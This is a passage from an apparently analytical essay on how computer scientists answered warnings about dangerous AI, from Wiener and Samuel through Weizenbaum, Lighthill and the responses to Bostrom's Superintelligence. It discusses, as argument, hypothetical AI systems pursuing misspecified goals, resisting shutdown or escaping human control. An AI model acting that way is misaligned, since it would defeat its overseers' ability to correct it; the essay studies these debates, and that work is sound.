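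The two cases differ most in what people disputed. Before 1939 physicists doubted that anyone could release nuclear energy, but nobody doubted that a working bomb would destroy a city. In AI, many researchers accept that very capable systems are possible but deny that they would be dangerous. A bomb is also meant to destroy, whereas the AI catastrophe that most worries people would be an accident. So the physicists who kept working after 1944 show how people behave when they accept a danger, but they show very little about why others might deny one.

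The better parallel is the fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which would also have been an accident. Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety, made this comparison in 2025, urging AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superhuman system, as Compton and his colleagues had calculated the risk of the first bomb test. Tegmark estimated that probability at above 90% for one method of supervising such a system. But Konopinski could rely on well-tested laws about how hot gases radiate, and could put an upper limit on what he didn't know. Nobody has comparable laws for the goals of an AI system. Tegmark's figure comes from a simplified model of contests between AI systems and their overseers, and a sceptic can reject the model without making any mistake in physics or arithmetic. The companies could still copy the physicists' method of describing a mechanism,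 assuming the worst about whatever they haven't measured, and stating the remaining safety margin.

Secrecy and war also limit the comparison. Rotblat was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and had to pretend he was worried about his wife in Poland. The military could stop a petition by calling it a security risk. Silence in 1945 is therefore weak evidence of what anyone thought. AI researchers may have confidentiality agreements and shares to consider, but they can change employers, publish their doubts and sign open letters, as many have. Their silence, or their denial that there is any danger, is somewhat better evidence of what they believe.

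The war also gave the physicists an unusually strong reason to carry on, because an enemy might build the bomb first. People make a similar argument about AI, saying that a less careful company or a hostile country would otherwise take the lead. The physicists' experience is a reason to be wary of this argument. Their fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939 but turned out to be groundless by the end of 1944. Of the scientists who had joined because of that fear, only Rotblat is known to have left when it ended.

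The physicists fully believed the bomb was dangerous, and most of them kept working on it. So a machine learning researcher who keeps building AI doesn't necessarily doubt that it is dangerous.

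## Two early disputes: Samuel against Wiener, McCarthy against Weizenbaum

The physicists mostly argued about how to handle a danger they all accepted. By 1960 computer researchers were arguing about whether their machines were dangerous, which is closer to the present dispute about AI. In two of these arguments, a respected scientist published a warning and a founder of AI research published a rebuttal.

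### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in Science, he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. People took this to mean that a machine could always be corrected, so they dismissed the danger.

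Wiener's main counterexample was an IBM checkers program. It scored possible moves on factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, and gave each factor a numerical weight. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed past games, and worked out which weights were most closely associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. It could still consider only the factors he had supplied, but Wiener thought it had clearly escaped the programmer's complete control.

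Wiener's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A learning machine can develop strategies that its designers did not foresee.
2. People may be able to understand any machine eventually, but perhaps not until long after it has acted.
3. People who don't understand what a machine is doing won't know when to stop it, so the power to stop it isn't enough.
4. The purpose that designers give a machine may differ from what they really want.
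5. So if a machine acts quickly and irreversibly, a mistake in its purpose can do its damage before anyone corrects it.

For the third step he compared us to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't sense the position of their limbs. For the fourth he imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier.

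He also considered a machine trained to fight a nuclear war. It couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so its designers would have to use war games. If the scoring rules differed from the country's goals, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation. He wrote that we had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one "we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

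This is a clear early statement of the alignment problem. It doesn't include instrumental convergence, since Wiener never argued that a machine would try to avoid being switched off. The bottle factory is a problem even if machines never dominate people, but Wiener also considered that possibility. He compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up dominating their Roman masters, and he took seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

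The article was a fairly mild identity threat. Wiener told scientists to keep asking whether their work served human ends and not to assume that faster progress was always better. But he blamed the public for misunderstanding machines and praised the checkers program for its originality.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written that program, replied in Science later the same year with an article he called a refutation. He argued mainly that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmer's intentions.

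The point about will is a substantive objection to part of what Wiener wrote. If machines have no will, the comparison with slaves is misleading, and anyone who expects machines to seize control has to explain where the desire would come from. But the objection doesn't apply to the bottle factory, which ruins its owner without having a will.

Samuel's point about intentions is ambiguous. If a programmer's intentions are whatever the program specifies, Samuel was right, but he conceded Wiener's fourth step, because people can specify something they don't want. If intentions are what the programmer actually wants, he denied that step and needed to explain why specifications would never go wrong. His own program shows the difference. Everything it did followed from his instructions, because he wrote the rule for changing its weights, but it beat him, so he could not have foreseen all its moves.

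Samuel's objection gets a mixed result on the first of the four sorting questions, whether an objection denies a premise. It challenges the idea of a machine takeover but mostly doesn't answer the arguments about speed and mistaken purposes. It does well on whether an objection addresses the claim or the person, because it is about machines, not Wiener.

Samuel's later remarks are worse. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a more cheerful paper that Wiener had written in 1952. He also remarked on Wiener's state of mind, saying that the later Wiener had "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

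The 1981 comments also suggest that Samuel applied an uneven standard of evidence. He praised the 1952 paper as level-headed, but observed that Wiener's calm had rested partly on a mistaken belief that computers would always be severely limited. He still treated the early calm as sensible and the later worry as close to an illness, even though the failure of that belief might have made the worry more understandable.

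Another of Samuel's reasons was that by 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and Wiener's fears looked largely unjustified. This is fair evidence about the computers of the time. It is weaker evidence against Wiener's argument, which applied only if machines acted too fast to correct, and which he had not tied to any date. Samuel did not return to the problem of mistaken purposes in these comments, so he deserves little credit for engaging with the other side's answer.

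Samuel's central claim is weaker when applied to systems trained on data. He chose the factors his checkers program considered, and the program learned only how to weigh them. The designers of a modern neural network choose its structure, its training data and a measure of success. Training then sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can easily interpret, so it is hard to say that the designers intended everything the network does.

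The claim still has some merit. A system's ability to do something doesn't show that it will try to, so anyone who predicts that it will seek power still has to explain how training would produce that tendency. Instrumental convergence is an attempt at such an explanation. Samuel's view also leaves responsibility with the people who build a machine, who can't excuse themselves by saying that it decided for itself.

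Samuel's motives are harder to judge. A man eager for glory might have welcomed Wiener's statement that his program was original. Samuel rejected the compliment, though his own account gave the credit to the programmer, who was Samuel himself. He also worked for IBM, which sold computers. Histories of AI report that its customers at the time found talk of thinking machines frightening, so a reassuring article suited his employer. That would be a commercial motive rather than a wish to protect his self-image, and he may also have believed what he wrote.

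### Broken promises and the Lighthill report

Samuel wrote before AI's unfulfilled promises had done the field much harm. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Others expected good machine translation, especially from Russian, and expected computers to take over much of the work of managers and military commanders.

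In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months on his survey, which appeared the next year with comments from several scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He saw respectable progress in automation and brain research, but thought the bridge had produced little and doubted the reasons for funding it. He wrote that progress in speech recognition and translation had been very disappointing.

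Lighthill also speculated about motives, mentioning a theory that men work hard at creative pursuits, including science, to compensate for being unable to bear children. Sceptics can invent unflattering psychological explanations for researchers' behaviour as easily as alarmists can.

The council had its own interests. Researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex were asking for expensive American computers, and Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, citing work by the historian Jon Agar, reports that Lighthill was given a fairly strong indication of what he was expected to find. Money for basic AI research in Britain dried up soon afterwards, and the academic establishment lost confidence in the field for almost a decade. In the abstract of *What is science for?* (2020), Agar says only that people have held the report largely responsible for the slowdown.

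Researchers in the field disagreed about Lighthill's criticism. Donald Michie, who directed the Edinburgh department, defended its work passionately and asked for more money. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who saw AI as a tool for understanding the brain and preferred to call himself a cognitive scientist, sided with Lighthill. As in the gamer studies, the man who identified more with the group took the criticism worse. But Michie also had more money at stake, and the two men disagreed about what the subject was for, so we can't tell from this example whether their reactions came from identity, interest or judgement.

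John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led the AI laboratory at Stanford, objected strongly to the report. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* complained that Lighthill's three categories left out the main subject, which was how problem-solving works, whether in a brain or a machine. But in a section headed "Did We Deserve It?", he wrote that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with specific dates and been wrong, and he wished they would state their hopes more cautiously. He called the field's success so far "only moderate" in effect, and admitted that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs had not improved enough by 1978.

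In the United States the causes were different. McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, doubted that the report had done much harm outside Britain. He blamed the Mansfield Amendment, an early 1970s law that restricted the Defense Department to research with direct military relevance and so favoured short-term projects.

It happened again in the 1980s, when companies sold "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Some market researchers predicted annual AI sales of $4 billion by 1990, but by that year the estimates had fallen to hundreds of millions at most. The British civil servant Martin Lam, whose rejoinder appears in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, quoted a newsletter that declared an "AI winter". He noted that some people in Britain already used the phrase for the years after Lighthill.

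A researcher who lived through this had good reason to distrust dramatic claims about AI, including warnings. Predictions that machines would soon match human intelligence had been wrong, and the whole field had suffered as a result. A warning that machines will soon surpass us depends on much the same kind of forecast, so someone can discount it without feeling guilty about anything.

McCarthy was also cautious about promises. In 1990 he thought human-level AI might take anywhere from 5 to 500 years, because it needed conceptual advances that nobody could schedule. Distrust of hype can still become self-protection when researchers avoid a subject only because they fear losing funding again. Distrust of hype is also a much better reason to doubt predicted dates than to doubt the danger, and it can't explain Samuel's reply, which came more than a decade before the Lighthill report.

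### Weizenbaum's book and McCarthy's review

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, which The Guardian (2023) calls the first chatbot. The program imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. It disturbed Weizenbaum that people responded to it as if it were a sympathetic companion, and this helped prompt his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *A Computer and Its Man*, a review held by RAND, the American research institute, says the book was meant to show that there are things computers ought not to do and research that nobody ought to carry out.

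Unlike Wiener, who had worried about machines doing what we don't want, Weizenbaum worried about them doing exactly what we want when we are wrong to want it. So the book doesn't argue for catastrophic risk, and McCarthy's rejection of it can't directly test the defensiveness hypothesis. But the book threatened AI researchers' self-image far more than Wiener's article had. Weizenbaum compared the compulsive programmer to a gambler with boundless faith in his own cleverness, and suggested that many scientists shared that faith. He also quoted his colleagues' failed predictions at length.

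McCarthy replied in a review called "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, went through McCarthy's objections one by one, and by this account several of them addressed the argument directly. The most important was about psychotherapy. McCarthy held that if a task is wrong, neither a human nor a machine should do it. Since therapy is sometimes right, he saw no objection to a computer providing it if the computer could cure people.

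Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, but does terrible harm. He feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and would spread an image of humanity that would damage the culture. The central disagreement was whether a good result for the patient is enough to justify the therapy. But Weizenbaum's fear is partly a prediction about how patients would react, and McCarthy was entitled to ask for evidence, which Weizenbaum did not offer in his reply.

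They also exchanged ordinary philosophical objections and replies. They disagreed about whether science is the only reliable source of knowledge, and Weizenbaum asked whether McCarthy had used science to establish that his children were his own. McCarthy also worried that Weizenbaum's moral maxims were so vague that a priesthood would have to interpret them. Weizenbaum replied that he meant the opposite, that people don't need experts to tell them what is right.

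Some of McCarthy's other criticisms seem to have been aimed at claims Weizenbaum had not made. McCarthy took him to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum pointed to a passage where he had written that he could see no limit to a computer's intelligence. He thought that this intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human matters, because a computer does not grow up as a person does. McCarthy's mistake could be read as a sign of defensiveness, since it replaces a moral argument with a technical one that is easier to rebut. However, the book may just have been unclear, because the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who worked on AI at Stanford and wrote a much friendlier review, had a similar impression. Lederberg (1976) thought Weizenbaum was predicting that machines would never emulate human creative imagination to any significant degree.

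McCarthy's remaining points were about Weizenbaum himself. He repeatedly traced the book to "new left" politics, and he warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum compared the political label to calling people "commies" and called the remark about tenure indecent. Neither of McCarthy's points bears on whether computers should treat patients. They are defensive objections, although McCarthy also raised substantive ones in the same review.

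### Three reviews from Stanford

In November 1976 Stanford's AI laboratory published McCarthy's review together with Lederberg's and one by the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, according to a catalogue entry for *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports* (Knuth, Buchanan and colleagues, 1976). All three men worked on AI at Stanford, so their reviews make a useful comparison.

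Buchanan (1976), in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, wrote that even readers who already understood computers could benefit from "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria". Lederberg conceded more, agreeing that many early workers had made extravagant prophecies that were wrong. He also expected programs to grow beyond anything their programmers had written out in detail, and said that nobody should trust such a program just because its original design was intelligent. That view is close to Wiener's and far from Samuel's.

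Lederberg was protective of the field too. He complained that criticism like Weizenbaum's might disparage researchers with modest and achievable goals. That complaint is about the criticism's effect on the field, not whether it is correct. But he also made several real arguments and concessions, so it would be unfair to classify his whole review by that one remark.

The reviewers also responded differently to Weizenbaum's replies. In a message that September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that Lederberg had revised his review, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments, while McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his. Lederberg clearly engaged better with the reply he received. McCarthy may have considered his and found it unconvincing, but he kept at least one claim that Weizenbaum had contradicted with a quotation.

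McCarthy had more of his identity invested in AI than Lederberg, who had already won a Nobel Prize for genetics, and this could explain why McCarthy was harsher. A combative temperament or a sincere belief that the book was bad philosophy could also explain it. McCarthy thought Weizenbaum had written the book because of politics and a university quarrel, and Weizenbaum thought McCarthy was preoccupied with power. We can read both men's arguments in the reviews and replies, but we have to infer their motives, as they did with each other.

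## How AI researchers answered Superintelligence, 2014 to 2017

Samuel and McCarthy answered their critics as individuals. In 2008 the field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the question of dangerous machines. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* made the question famous, and many AI researchers answered it in public.

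### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the AAAI's president, brought together 25 researchers to discuss the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni among them, and both later became prominent sceptics. The AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", so its job included public perception.

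The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The biologists had faced an urgent problem. The panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), noted in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI researchers, by contrast, openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

The panelists mostly doubted that computers would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and about AI's promise. The chairs' interim report mentions a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" but doesn't set it out, so the plan to reassure the public looks like concern for the field's reputation.

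But the panelists also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. Yampolskiy quotes them at length as an example of AI risk scepticism, but ends the quotation just before the sentence where they call for research.

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because computers were finally starting to see and hear. By then Google, Facebook and Baidu had commercial interests in AI on a scale new to the field. If Selman was right, researchers became more worried just as they had more money to lose, which technical judgement explains better than self-interest. But he was only one observer and gave no figures.

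### What Bostrom asked the field to accept

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom added to the common argument for AI risk that the step from human-level AI to something far more intelligent might be short, because a machine that can do good computer science can help design a better machine. People would then have little time to correct a mistake. He also argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so nobody should assume that its intelligence would make it kind. If he is right, researchers must solve the alignment problem before they build such a system.

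Stuart Russell explained the main technical problem in a reply to sceptics, quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on AI risk and was a party to the dispute.) A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be terrible. A car whose only objective was a short journey would ignore its passengers' comfort and pedestrians' safety.

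Bostrom did not claim that any of this was imminent, and he thought experts' typical forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. His argument also did not require machines to be conscious or malicious.

*Superintelligence* threatened AI researchers' identity more directly than Wiener's article had. Many of them hoped to build machines as intelligent as people, and Bostrom argued that success might kill everyone. He compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, a line quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking added their own warnings, and MIRI complained that most people had learned only that Hawking found AI scary. Many researchers were therefore responding to headlines about killer robots, so their replies could be fair responses to the newspapers even if they answered Bostrom poorly.

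### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by asking experts. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. The single question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the results. Eighty fellows replied, or 41%:

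| Answer | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

That September, in MIT Technology Review, Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the headline, experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He also quoted comments from some of the fellows, including one who called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

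Russell had taken part in the poll, and he replied in the same magazine with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. He had asked about dates, and then reasoned like this:

1. Most experts think superintelligence is more than 25 years away, if it ever comes.
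2. Anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
3. Something beyond the foreseeable horizon is not a threat.
4. So most experts don't think superintelligence is a threat.

Russell was a counterexample, since he had ticked "more than 25 years" and was very worried. Dafoe and Russell added that, by the same reasoning, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also said one could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

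The answer options also grouped together people with very different views. Someone who saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would someone who expected it in 500 years, though the first person has good reason to worry now. Only the 20 or so people who answered "never" denied a premise of Bostrom's argument.

Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers a more relevant question, how good or bad human-level AI would be for humanity. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad. But only 29 of the 100 replied, and Etzioni had more answers and a better response rate. The two surveys hardly conflict, since Bostrom's respondents typically gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which was also more than 25 years away.

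Etzioni's objection is strongest as an appeal to testimony. The people who build AI know how hard it is, so if almost none of them expect superintelligence within a generation, the rest of us can worry about something else. The best reply is again that safety work takes time. Two advocates of such work had estimated that it would take several decades in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

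In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for the Trump comparison, as he had already done privately to Bostrom. He repeated that scientists should judge the risk from data, and said of their other differences that "time will tell". He never explained why a distant danger is not a danger, so his case does poorly on the question of whether the speaker engages with the answer. The insult he quoted was also about the person rather than the claim.

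The fellows answered Etzioni's poll anonymously, so none of them had to protect the field's public image, yet most still thought superintelligence was far away. That leaves protecting their self-image and honest technical judgement as explanations, and the poll can't distinguish between them.

### Two catalogues of objections

Russell and Yampolskiy both tried to classify the sceptics' replies. In *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Russell described the "But, but, but..." he could see forming in the heads of technical audiences. He divided these reactions into denial, which holds that the problem isn't real; deflection, which accepts the problem but says we shouldn't try to solve it; and instant solutions of the form "can't we just do ABC?" He thought some of the denials were wishful thinking and others were more substantial.

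Yampolskiy's list is longer. He sorted the objections into priorities ("too far"), technical issues ("superintelligence is impossible"), AI safety ("AI safety can't be done today"), ethics ("let the smarter beings win"), bias ("keep it quiet") and miscellaneous. He also classified the sceptics themselves, with categories such as people who have not read the literature and people who have a conflict of interest.

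Russell and Yampolskiy are both parties to the dispute, and this affects how they classify objections. Russell's deflectors include people who think there are "more important things to focus on than the end of civilization", a description of their view that none of them would accept. Yampolskiy lists "majority of AI researchers is not worried" under bias, although expert opinion is ordinary evidence. He calls most AI researchers the wrong experts because they don't specialise in safety. In a later survey of the same arguments, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy set out to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but a few pages later they write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

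Their lists are still useful for finding objections.

### Distance and prediction

Ng had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In early 2015 he told a journalist that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* also gives his reasons. Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He argued that people must learn differently from translation programs, which had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. He also said that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he didn't know how to work on it productively.

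That last point is the strong part of the objection, because early work on a problem can be useless if nobody yet knows what the problem will look like. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, made the same case by comparing AI safety research to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

Russell replied to the Mars analogy that we are already putting huge resources into more capable AI, so a closer comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. In December 2015, at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave examples of what researchers could usefully do, including making systems people can interrupt, containing them, and keeping their goals stable. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on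 machine learning*, reported his suggestions from a symposium she had helped to organise for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

At the same symposium, Ng repeated his overpopulation analogy, this time about Alpha Centauri, and argued that even the best forecasters can't predict anything five years ahead. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, answered that someone with no idea what will happen after five years can't rule out general AI in twenty. Ng's claim about forecasting also fits badly with his own "hundreds of years", which is a very long forecast.

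However, Ng was less dismissive than his slogan suggested. At NIPS he said that long-term safety research wasn't his cup of tea but that someone should do it. A few months later, according to Fortune (2016), he said he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one. He had already served on the AAAI's committee. He objected to the timing in the risk argument, and he mostly addressed the claim rather than the people making it. But he kept describing the danger as machines that become evil or sentient, which Bostrom had not predicted.

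In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued that people were again misjudging how soon human-level AI would arrive. He cited a study of 95 forecasts made since 1950, in which experts had done no better than amateurs and both groups tended to put it 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. He said that a program that can label pictures of cats doesn't know what a cat is, and that more computing power alone would not give it that knowledge. He compared AI to aviation, which took a century to produce a winged aircraft that could land on a branch.

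In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, Brooks (2015) argued that the underlying error is to guess what else a machine can do from one thing it does well, as we can with a person. He extended the argument in a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, where he also warned against assuming that exponential progress will continue.

This is a substantive objection, and Brooks applied it to AI's "promise and danger" alike. He expected that with spectacular luck we might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, a prediction that would not help sell robots. But after concluding that everybody just guesses, he confidently guessed that malevolent AI was centuries away. Kaj Sotala, who had co-written the study of forecasts, commented that it did not support such confidence in either direction. Brooks also called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering", which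 adds nothing to his argument.

### Machines without a will

Etzioni had raised a better objection in 2014 than the one he based on the poll. He wrote that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy", assuming that a smart computer will create its own goals. Brooks similarly thought a dangerous AI would need intent, which deep learning did not provide.

The strongest form of this objection is that instrumental convergence does not follow from intelligence. A route planner finds good routes but has no goal of getting anyone to drive them, and it has no reason to resist being switched off. Perhaps designers can make far more intelligent systems that work the same way, giving answers without pursuing goals. Samuel had made a cruder version of this argument against Wiener.

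The best reply is that useful systems will need goals because people will want them to carry out tasks. As in Wiener's bottle factory, a badly chosen goal can do harm even if the machine has no will of its own. Russell was concerned with a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of such a goal, and he set aside "spooky emergent consciousness". His reply works well against the claim that a dangerous machine must be malicious, but it is less decisive against the route planner, which has no goal outside its task.

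Some people at the time questioned Etzioni's motives instead of addressing this argument. On LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, one commenter on *AI will empower us not exterminate us* decided that his view had to be "motivated cognition", because no smart person could otherwise reach it. Etzioni's history makes that doubtful, since he had understood the issue for twenty years and still thought the danger exaggerated. Yampolskiy notes that Etzioni was an early leader in AI safety, and in 1994 Etzioni and Daniel Weld published a paper urging researchers to build software agents that would not harm people.

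### Distraction, regulation and funding

Ng's usual complaint by 2017 was that talk of killer robots covered up a more serious issue, which was that software would compete with many people for their jobs. Lynch (2017) reports him saying that Silicon Valley needed to own up to this. Other critics pointed to discrimination, privacy and labour rights, and still do, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes.

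This objection is a judgement about priorities, and it can be a good one, because attention is limited and present harms have victims we can identify. The best reply is that the two concerns need not compete, since research on making AI systems reliable and understandable helps with both. Whether they compete for politicians' time is a factual question, and neither side offered much evidence. Ng's version of the objection was hardly defensive, since it drew attention to damage that his own industry was about to do. The AAAI panel's version was more protective, since the panel wanted to shift attention to shorter-term challenges and teach the public about AI's promise.

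The fear of regulation is clearest in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. A panel of seventeen, including Etzioni and Brooks, considered how AI would affect a typical North American city over the next fifteen years. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Bostrom could have accepted this, since he had not called the threat imminent. They went further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, but gave little argument for that.

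The panelists warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI down or drive it underground, and that "scare-mongering" might turn people against technologies that could benefit everyone. They thought regulating AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and a medical device raises different issues from a drone. They argued that governments should regulate each use separately.

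Their case against a general AI law is a serious argument about policy. They also suggested that fear could backfire by impeding work on safety. But neither point bears on whether superintelligence would be dangerous. If it would be, slowing down might be justified despite the drawbacks, and separate agencies for cars, drugs and aircraft might all miss a danger that comes from general-purpose systems.

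The panel's standards were uneven too. The panelists expected self-driving cars to become commonplace soon and reorganise cities, and they thought that in the long term most people's labour might be worth too little to live on. Machines that could replace that much labour would have to be very capable, so the panelists should have better explained why more dangerous abilities were out of reach.

Still, the seventeen predicted mass economic redundancy, which people worried only about the field's image would probably not have done. They also asked for more public money to study AI's social effects and for legal protection for outsiders who investigate companies' systems. However, five of them had served on the AAAI panel, so the two reports are not independent samples of expert opinion.

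Researchers mostly voiced in private the plainly defensive worry that warnings about AI would reduce the field's funding. The worry is understandable after the AI winters but looks mistaken for this period. Krakovna reported that attendance at NIPS almost doubled in 2015, and that OpenAI announced itself there with $1 billion in pledges and a mission to keep AI beneficial. Musk, one of the most vocal people warning about AI, was among its backers.

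### The 2015 open letter

In January 2015, months after *Superintelligence* appeared, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Russell, Horvitz, Selman, the founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. They had as much of their identity invested in AI as anyone, which counts against the idea that the field as a whole refused to listen.

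The letter was easy to sign, though, because it called for AI systems that do what people want and for research on avoiding "pitfalls", without mentioning extinction. An attached document on research priorities did discuss losing control of very intelligent systems. LeCun, who signed the letter, later became one of the best-known opponents of the idea that AI threatens human survival, so signing showed a willingness to support safety research rather than agreement with Bostrom.

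The blogger Scott Alexander collected stronger statements in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post listing leading researchers who took extreme risk seriously. He was answering articles implying that real AI researchers were unconcerned. His list refutes the claim that only outsiders were worried, but it can't show how common the worry was among researchers, because he selected people who had it.

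Alexander also noticed that the two camps recommended nearly the same thing. As Krakovna (2015) recounts in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, both sceptics and believers thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, though they differed in emphasis. Ng and the AAAI panel both fit this pattern. Much of the heated disagreement was apparently about tone and publicity, where identity threat is a plausible cause, and less about what anyone should do.

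### What progress has changed

The claim that powerful AI is centuries away has held up worst. In 2016 the Stanford panel wrote that each application needs years of specialised research and its own careful construction. A single language model can now translate, write software and work on difficult mathematics. Brooks doubted that more computing power would do much, but together with more data it produced a large part of the improvement. Ng was right that translation programs learn from far more text than any person reads, and today's models still do, but they translate well anyway.

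Etzioni deserves credit for saying what would change his mind. According to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he later proposed several warning signs that general AI was coming: programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success on limited versions of the Turing test. One such test uses ambiguous sentences. In an example that Selman credited to Etzioni, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the program must say whether the ball or the table was made of Styrofoam. Language models now answer such questions easily. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, though they can't yet go everywhere a human driver can.

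Progress has also weakened Littman's objection, since researchers can now run safety experiments on capable systems. But these systems may differ from the ones that eventually need the safeguards, so some of the work could still turn out to be irrelevant.

Brooks's broader point about prediction still holds, although the most embarrassing errors since 2014 have been in the opposite direction from the ones he listed. Stanford's third One Hundred Year Study report appeared in November 2026, and a summary in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes a technology that has outrun "both expectations and governance". The One Hundred Year Study report also warns that scaling is hitting limits and that AI is not yet covering its costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. Brooks's warning about exponentials applies to anyone who now assumes that AI will keep improving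 at the recent rate.

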